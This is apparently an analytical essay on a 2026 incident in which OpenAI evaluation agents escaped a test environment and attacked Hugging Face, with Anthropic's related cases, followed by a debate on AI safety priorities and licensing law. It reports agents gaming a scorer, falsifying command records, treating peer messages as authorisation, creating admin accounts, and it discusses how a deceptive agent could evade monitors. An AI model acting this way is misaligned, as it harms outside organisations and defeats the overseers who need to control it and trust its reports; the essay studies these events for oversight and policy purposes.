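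Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its records of the intrusion contained OpenAI's name. The two companies traced the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing what they had found, which supports sharing warnings quickly.

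### Halting the agents and finding every copy

The decisive alert came just after noon UTC on 19 July. Over the next four and a half hours, agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's research systems. According to OpenAI, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down the message board early on 20 July. Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different internal model and used material that earlier agents had left behind before their run was ended.

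OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. A developer can't promise to withdraw a model if it needs ten days to find every version, and an agent trying to preserve a copy of itself would make the search harder.

The company then moved the weights to restricted storage and delayed its main reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August. Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" had asked for ways to slow development deliberately, and the incident gave one company a reason to do so on its own, at least for a while.

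OpenAI also now says that after the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was real, so a rule like this would probably have stopped the evaluation if OpenAI had put the alert in that category. The company is defining who can halt a run and who can approve restarting it. These ordinary management reforms address the failures of June and July more directly than a better test of the model would.

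### Which licence would have applied?

A release licence would not have covered the main model, because OpenAI used it only for internal research and never intended to release it. The licensing law could have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. But OpenAI had removed some of that model's usual safeguards for the evaluation to measure its full hacking ability, so an auditor's approval of the public version would have revealed little about the version in the test.

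The amended law would have created more chances to intervene. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its developer would probably have needed a permit to train it. Auditors would also have tested it partway through training. When OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to the model, it found that serious unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both become more common as training went on. An auditor who searched the same records in June might have found this, but only by examining the agents' actions as well as their scores.

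Requiring permission before internal use leaves a loophole if the law exempts low-risk work in an isolated environment, because OpenAI could have said that these agents were only taking a test in one. After the July incident, legislatures should not assume that an environment described as isolated limits what an agent can reach. Any run in which a capable model can use tools should count as internal use.

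Any law based on audits has a further problem, because the dangerous activity was itself a safety test. Requiring more such tests with the usual safeguards off would create more opportunities for similar incidents. Auditors would need to follow the same containment rules as developers.

### Rules and peer pressure among the agents

In ExploitGym, the agents were told to use only the intended flaw and that any other method would fail. This rule and its penalty did not make them comply, and many tried to falsify the evidence instead. Wijk and colleagues found faked records of commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, although all the examples they noticed were small experiments.

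Some agents also accepted the penalty for the sake of the others. To learn more about the scorer, the group needed members to try things that would probably ruin their own chances of passing. Agents with little time left volunteered, and others gave in to pressure. One agreed to end its run early when its peers urged it to, though it had a very large budget left. Penalizing an individual agent is evidently a poor deterrent when that agent values what the others will gain.

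Review by other agents gave little protection. One agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. A different agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a plan and took their silence as consent. However, some agents refused to join the attack, and one considered a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset manipulative and successfully vetoed it.

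None of the agents the investigators studied alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six in which an agent considered doing so. One agent noted that there was no user to notify, and others did not think reporting was their job. OpenAI could give every agent a simple way to contact the security team and train agents to use it. A misaligned agent would not use it, but one honest report from the group of 1,200 might have been enough to alert the team.

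### Six days of outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood in before its own investigation had finished. Their researchers spent six days at the company over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. At first they had about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them many more. METR took no payment, as usual, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

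OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked, or whether the planned repairs were adequate. So the investigators could explain what the agents did, but not why a responder let the run continue on 27 June. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

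Outsiders could not run the main model because OpenAI had quarantined it. The quarantine was a sensible precaution, but it prevented them from checking whether the model would do the same thing again, or something worse. A future inquiry could run the model on separate hardware under joint control.

The investigators also acknowledged that, because their access was voluntary, a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting them. This concern influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. By contrast, the American board that investigates air crashes can demand evidence by law, so it doesn't need an airline's goodwill to investigate future crashes.

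OpenAI came under pressure to disclose more soon after its admission. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that other AI executives wanted details, and OpenAI promised a technical report overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. When the reports appeared, OpenAI had still not disclosed the exact prompt it gave the agents, according to Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

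METR had published a broader proposal on 28 July for companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and submit the worst to investigations that independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth. According to The Decoder, the investigators would be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

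METR addressed this proposal to companies, but a legislature could make such inquiries compulsory. The law would have to specify which incidents require an inquiry and let the investigators set their own questions. Inquiries should cover the organisation as well as the agents, because people decided to continue on 27 June and to restart on 7 July. Court cases may not be a substitute for these inquiries. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins says the law on hacking by AI is unclear, because the crime depends on *knowingly* breaking in, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

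### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside firm's misconfigured test environment left them connected. OpenAI's disclosure was useful as a warning because it brought these three incidents to light, but it is less reassuring that nobody at Anthropic had noticed them before.

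Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company's first automated search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. A wider search of 481 million found no others. Four cases are a small sample for judging a search method, but the miss shows why an authority shouldn't treat a company's first count as complete.

The causes were partly different from those at OpenAI. Claude did not have to break out of its test environment, because the environment was already open. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them with new rules for testers, and moved 150 product engineers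 to work mainly on security.

Anthropic gave outside investigators more generous terms than OpenAI did. METR had an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who could share confidential information.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model then took unauthorised actions online. Containment rules should therefore cover tests run by government bodies as well as those run by companies.

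### Did institutions fail, or did people make fixable mistakes?

A pessimist can point out that a leading AI company overlooked these agents for weeks, even though they crashed a shared service and wrote openly about what they were doing. The company would probably miss agents that were better at hiding. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

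An optimist can argue that OpenAI already had much of what it needed. It monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. In a test it designed afterwards, the instructions and software it uses in its public products reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold. Staff had also seen the message board, and someone could have stopped the run.

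OpenAI's estimate probably overstates somewhat how well monitoring would have worked, because the company made it after learning what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the June alert already gave the company two weeks to act. Still, the optimist explains this incident better. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have required no scientific breakthrough and would probably have prevented the attack.

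Fixing these faults may not prevent the next incident. The Boeing 737 MAX also failed because of ordinary organisational mistakes, even though the aviation industry had decades of practice at avoiding them. Anthropic had similar incidents because of a different mistake. Companies will keep making mistakes while their agents get better at exploiting those mistakes, so repairs to individual faults are less useful than rules that work before people understand the fault. Two such rules are pausing when in doubt and keeping hazardous tests on machines that aren't connected to anything else.

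### What the case cannot show

The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the people overseeing them. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about how to avoid human detection. Agents seldom tried to disguise their reasoning, even while they tampered with records of their actions. The success of OpenAI's monitors in hindsight is therefore weak evidence of how well they would work on an agent that expects people to read its reasoning. The case also doesn't show what an agent would do to gain lasting power, because these agents mostly wanted a passing score.

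The evidence would also be much weaker if the agents were more deceptive. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They could not rule out that agents had altered some of the records after gaining wider access on 19 July.

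The incident did not test the strongest available limits. The agents could reach a shared service with its own internet connection, so nobody learned whether they could have escaped from machines with no such link. Because the barrier that failed was weak, its failure doesn't prove that a superhuman agent would get through every barrier.

An agent that planned to defeat its overseers would have had good reason to avoid almost everything that gave these agents away. It could have left no notes where staff might find them, kept its activity low enough not to cause an outage, and postponed any attack on an outside company that might report it. OpenAI would then not have received the warnings it overlooked in May, June and July.

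## Does a broad view of safety draw effort away from misalignment?

After the July incident, OpenAI needed responders who could stop a run and models that would refuse to join an attack. A company of that size can pay for both. But the field as a whole has limited money, limited attention from legislatures, and few people who know how to study a frontier model, so a safeguard that lowers the risk could still be a bad choice if it displaced something better.

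A broad view of safety can mean using more methods, such as laws and working practices alongside training and testing, or covering more harms, such as biased hiring software alongside agents that escape control. Sociotechnical writers often favour both, but covering more harms is more likely to draw effort away from misalignment. An inspector who checks what an agent can access is still working on misalignment, whereas a researcher who measures bias in hiring software is doing useful work on a different problem.

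### How the hardest problem could be left to nobody

A broad view of safety could draw effort away from misalignment even if everyone acts in good faith, because funders and ministries like results they can report. A team that tests hiring software can publish error rates within a year. A team trying to work out whether a superhuman agent would deceive its overseers has no such agent to test, and may have few results for a decade. If both teams count as "safety", the first will often win the grant. Spending on safety then rises every year, and officials reasonably conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem, even though nobody is responsible for the hardest part.

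There is some sign of this in the grants. Longterm Wiki, citing an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that Open Philanthropy (a large funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving) made $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024, 68 per cent of which went to evaluations and benchmarks. That fits the prediction that funding goes to what people can measure. It isn't clearly a mistake, though, because a licensing authority would depend on such evaluations. They would draw effort away from misalignment only if they measured the wrong things, and one funder's totals for one year can't show whether they did.

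Political attention may be scarcer than money. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most policymakers have never heard of the risk of extinction from superintelligence, but that most policy organisations act as if the difficulty were persuading them, and so worry about seeming respectable. If that is right, a minister could attend many meetings on AI safety without hearing about misaligned agents. Alfour started a campaign to tell politicians about extinction risk, so this is a participant's view of rival groups.

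The AI researcher Andrew Critch warns that members of large alliances may lose track of which goal they are supporting, because these alliances grow by blurring the differences between words such as "safety", "alignment" and "security" so that everyone can join.

### The case for breadth

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, think that a narrow definition also has drawbacks. If safety means preventing extinction, engineers who care about safety for other reasons may feel that the field is not for them. The public may conclude that safeguards matter only in extreme scenarios, and people who doubt those scenarios get a reason to resist the safeguards.

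To find out what safety researchers work on, one review searched two databases of academic papers for work on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, which closed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117 more. The review excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, had no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. It sorted the remaining 383 into eight types of risk.

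*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) groups AI safety papers by the problem they address. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example classifiers that fail because some of their training labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and included a few papers on extinction. About two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested practical remedies.

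These counts show that academics were already using the word "safety" broadly, but they are a poor measure of how much work there was on misalignment. A search for "robust" is bound to find many papers on robustness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all the discussion on forums such as LessWrong, where much of the writing about misaligned agents appears. A critic could also argue that, because agents that resist correction were the rarest topic, the counts are roughly what we would expect if a broad view of safety had drawn effort away from misalignment.

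Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that present fixes won't scale to superintelligence. She replies that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict rules through decades of learning from failures. This reply is weak if an agent hides its failures or needs to succeed only once. The second objection is that talk of extinction usefully focuses attention and funding. She replies that this focus becomes counterproductive when it crowds out other approaches or reduces public trust, and that visible benefits now can build support for long-term work.

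The second reply is more convincing, at least for some measures. She proposes a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation. Companies would mostly use it to report ordinary faults, but they could also use it to report an agent that probed the systems monitoring it, and the staff would already know how to read such reports. A programme to reduce bias in hiring software has no comparable use against misalignment.

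### What the figures show

Newer counts of papers give little support to the idea that other concerns are crowding out safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers at the conferences in its sample. Papers on AI ethics, which covers issues such as discrimination and unfair treatment, grew from 318 to 1,213 but stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of the total. Safety overtook ethics in 2025. At mainstream machine learning and language processing conferences, ethics fell to 4.2 per cent of papers, so ethics researchers have more reason to fear being crowded out. These counts don't show how many of the safety papers deal with misaligned agents.

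The two groups also seldom work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Ethics projects are therefore probably not taking up much of safety researchers' time. But the separation creates a different danger, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, call "compartmentalized coexistence". Each group keeps to its own agenda, and problems that lie between them are neglected. OpenAI had a similar problem on a small scale in June, when security staff and evaluation researchers each saw part of what the agents were doing.

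Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance in both groups. They recommend that ethics and safety researchers work together on such shared problems without pretending to agree about everything else. For example, both could work on giving auditors the right to inspect training records, which would help expose both discrimination and deception.

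Funding for safety is growing so quickly that a new auditing programme doesn't have to take money from alignment research. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, gave $400 million in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026. Its figures for all the funders it lists add up to about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice. Skilled people are harder to find than money, because they take years to train.

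The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* doesn't divide these sums by type of work, and it uses the term "AI safety" broadly. For example, it forecasts $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose "AI resilience" programme includes the effect of AI on young people as well as the safety of models.

The available figures show that safety research is growing fast and that the term "safety" covers many kinds of work. Counts of papers or grants can't establish whether this breadth has taken effort away from misalignment research, because that depends on what the same funders and researchers would have done otherwise.

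### Does alignment research serve the developers?

Some people worry instead that alignment gets too much attention. A 2023 article in The Conversation argued that the idea of alignment casts AI companies as guardians who protect users from rogue AI, when the companies' own systems may do the harm. It also objected that treating alignment as a technical problem lets technologists decide which risks and values count. Lazar and Nelson made a similar complaint that year.

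The computer scientist Stephen Casper makes the fullest version of the argument in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025). He starts from the familiar point that aligned systems can still cause a catastrophe through their interactions or through misuse. He thinks powerful AI will spread, as earlier technologies did, so some of the people who control it will almost certainly be reckless or malicious. He compares it to nuclear technology, which is aligned in the sense that it reliably does what its users want, whether that is generating electricity or destroying cities. The danger of nuclear war remains despite this, for institutional reasons.

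Casper also asks who benefits from the emphasis on alignment. If the main danger is a badly aligned system, the remedy is for a leading company to build a well-aligned one, which might bring that company trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic governments. He would make government capacity, transparency, accountability and disaster preparedness the field's core priorities.

By 2026 he had gone further, telling Liron Shapira on the podcast *Doom Debates* that he would halt research on making superintelligent systems do what their creators want. He exempts work on removing dangerous abilities from models, which is part of his own research. He still puts the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 per cent and would welcome a treaty to slow development.

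His main reason is the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use because people would run them more. If alignment research halves the danger of each deployment of a powerful system, but companies then deploy three times as many, the total danger rises by half. Krueger's "ditch of danger" describes a similar effect. In this example, the total rises only if deployment more than doubles, and Casper doesn't estimate how much it would grow. The paradox also applies to the institutions he prefers, as in the earlier example where a weak audit led to dangerous models getting access to a power grid.

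Critch takes a milder position, arguing that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. An obedient model will help its user write the code for a dangerous one. Interpretability helps developers understand their models, which helps them build stronger ones sooner. Critch concludes that researchers should explicitly model how companies and governments would use their results, as they would any other part of the system, not that they should stop. This is a sociotechnical demand on alignment research, and a researcher can meet it by, for example, giving a new monitoring method to outside auditors as well as to developers.

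The best evidence for Casper's view comes from ordinary misuse. He told Shapira about DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in April 2022. Its safeguards were so careful that he has never found an online community consistently using it to make sexual images of people without their consent. Stable Diffusion, released that August, was about as capable, but anyone could download it, and its training data included a lot of pornography. Such images are now easy to make, so OpenAI's safeguards did little to protect people overall.

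Shapira objected that society got to try again after each of these failures, and that a superintelligence might not allow that. Casper expects more room for error. He added that even a sudden takeover would probably begin with somebody neglecting well-known precautions. The July incident partly supports him, since staff could have stopped the evaluation in June. But it also counts against his comment under the 2025 essay that alignment is probably good enough already. Hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for, and even a lab that followed every known precaution would have had to contain them.

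### Why both kinds of work are needed

In the first reply to Casper's essay, Steven Byrnes, who works mainly on technical alignment, denied that alignment researchers generally think their work is sufficient. Byrnes said that practically all of them now talk about governance and competitive races as well. But Byrnes did think alignment work was necessary, because without a solution, people would know how to build ever more powerful systems that don't care whether humans live. Building them would be very profitable, and more people would learn how over time.

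Casper answered that he didn't oppose alignment solutions and was addressing frontier companies that focused on alignment out of proportion to its usefulness. A further reply in the same exchange compared alignment research to inventing better containment for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Some laboratories will ignore the best precautions, but that is no reason not to invent them. According to the reply, avoiding extinction requires either never building superintelligence, or both developing adequate precautions and making sure that everyone who needs to follow them does.

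A short formula makes the structure clearer. Let *a* be the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. If somebody does, let *b* be the chance that adequate safety methods exist by then, and *c* the chance that the relevant people follow them. The chance of survival is

*P* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*bc*.

| Case | *a* | *b* | *c* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.136 |
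| Better methods | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.172 |
| Better compliance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.172 |
| Better methods and compliance | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.244 |
| Better chance of never building it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.232 |

The numbers are invented, and they show only that methods and compliance multiply each other's value. When *c* is 0.2, raising *b* from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.036 to the chance of survival. If *c* were 0.8, the same improvement would add 0.144, four times as much. If nobody followed the methods, improving them would add nothing. The gain in the last row is large because going ahead succeeds only 4 per cent of the time in the starting case. This doesn't mean a permanent ban would be as easy to achieve as better methods.

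Casper and Byrnes could agree on the formula and still fund different things, because they disagree about the values of its terms. Casper thinks *b* is already fairly high and *c* is low. If so, the next dollar should go to institutions. Byrnes expects future AI to be much harder to align, which implies that *b* and *c* are both low. In the formula's terms, the Jevons argument is that *a* falls as *b* rises. In the table, if better methods reduced *a* from 0.1 to about 0.06, the gain from doubling *b* would disappear.

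Work on other harms doesn't affect the result of the formula unless it also changes *a*, *b* or *c*, so the worry about dilution is partly right. But that worry doesn't apply to institutional work on superhuman agents, which changes *a* through limits on training and *c* through inspection and penalties. Oversight also depends on technical evidence, because inspectors need to know what to look for.

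People can divide this labour among themselves. Another commenter on Casper's essay works on technical safety because their skills are most useful there, but broadly shares Casper's view and gives almost all their donations to AI governance. Großmann likewise denies that anyone can solve alignment once and for all, but wants alignment work to complement political and institutional measures rather than give way to them.

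### Would very capable AI solve the institutional problem?

In a different reply to Casper, a commenter rejected the word "neverending". If people manage to control or align powerful AI, the commenter wrote, "the gameboard for both global coordination and building institutions completely changes". The commenter argued that people can fix most coordination failures by being smarter, so the difficult period would last a few decades at most, and a wiser successor to present-day humanity would deal with any remaining problems. On this view, effort spent reforming today's institutions is largely wasted, because they will soon be obsolete.

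Casper suspected that this way of thinking assumes some small regime will take over the world, and warned that it can justify harmful acts. The commenter denied assuming that, and pointed out that the internet and mass democracy had already forced most governments to change how they work.

The prediction may well be right about some problems. Capable, trustworthy AI could help two governments design an arms agreement and check that both are keeping it. But many institutional problems are conflicts of interest, which greater intelligence doesn't remove. The two developers in the earlier example, who each gain by continuing, already understand their situation. They need someone who can penalise cheating, and an AI adviser that serves only one of them might help it cheat.

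The reply also holds only if people control or align the AI first, which depends partly on institutions. Institutions also determine who would be giving the orders during the transition. If that were one executive or one president, the wiser arrangements the commenter expects might depend on that person's willingness to share power. Although the argument is a good reason not to spend the next decade perfecting rules for today's chatbots, it doesn't justify neglecting the rules for the transition itself.

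### What the licensing law would displace

The audits in the imagined law would draw people away from alignment research, since both need people who can look for deception in a model's internal activity. If a country had 300 such people and the auditors hired 60, research would lose a fifth of them until universities trained more. The loss would be smaller if auditors could publish their methods and results, because a serious audit of a frontier model is also research on misalignment. The levy that pays for audits could also pay to train more people.

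A bigger risk is that the law grows to cover every harm. Legislators would be tempted to add tests for bias, copyright and fraud, since each has organised supporters and is easy to measure. Auditors given three months would then spend most of that time on the tests they could finish. Agencies that already supervise hiring or lending know those subjects better and could keep responsibility for them, with the same right to inspect models. If the legislature wants a single authority, it should give misalignment its own budget and staff, and stop managers from moving either when another problem is in the news.

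The law should also guard against the opposite substitution, in which a developer offers to spend more on alignment research in return for weaker limits on what its agents can access. The authority should refuse such offers, because the research may not succeed before the agents are in use. It could also require developers to report each year how many people and how much computing power they devote to alignment, security and oversight of internal models. These reports would begin to supply the missing figures.
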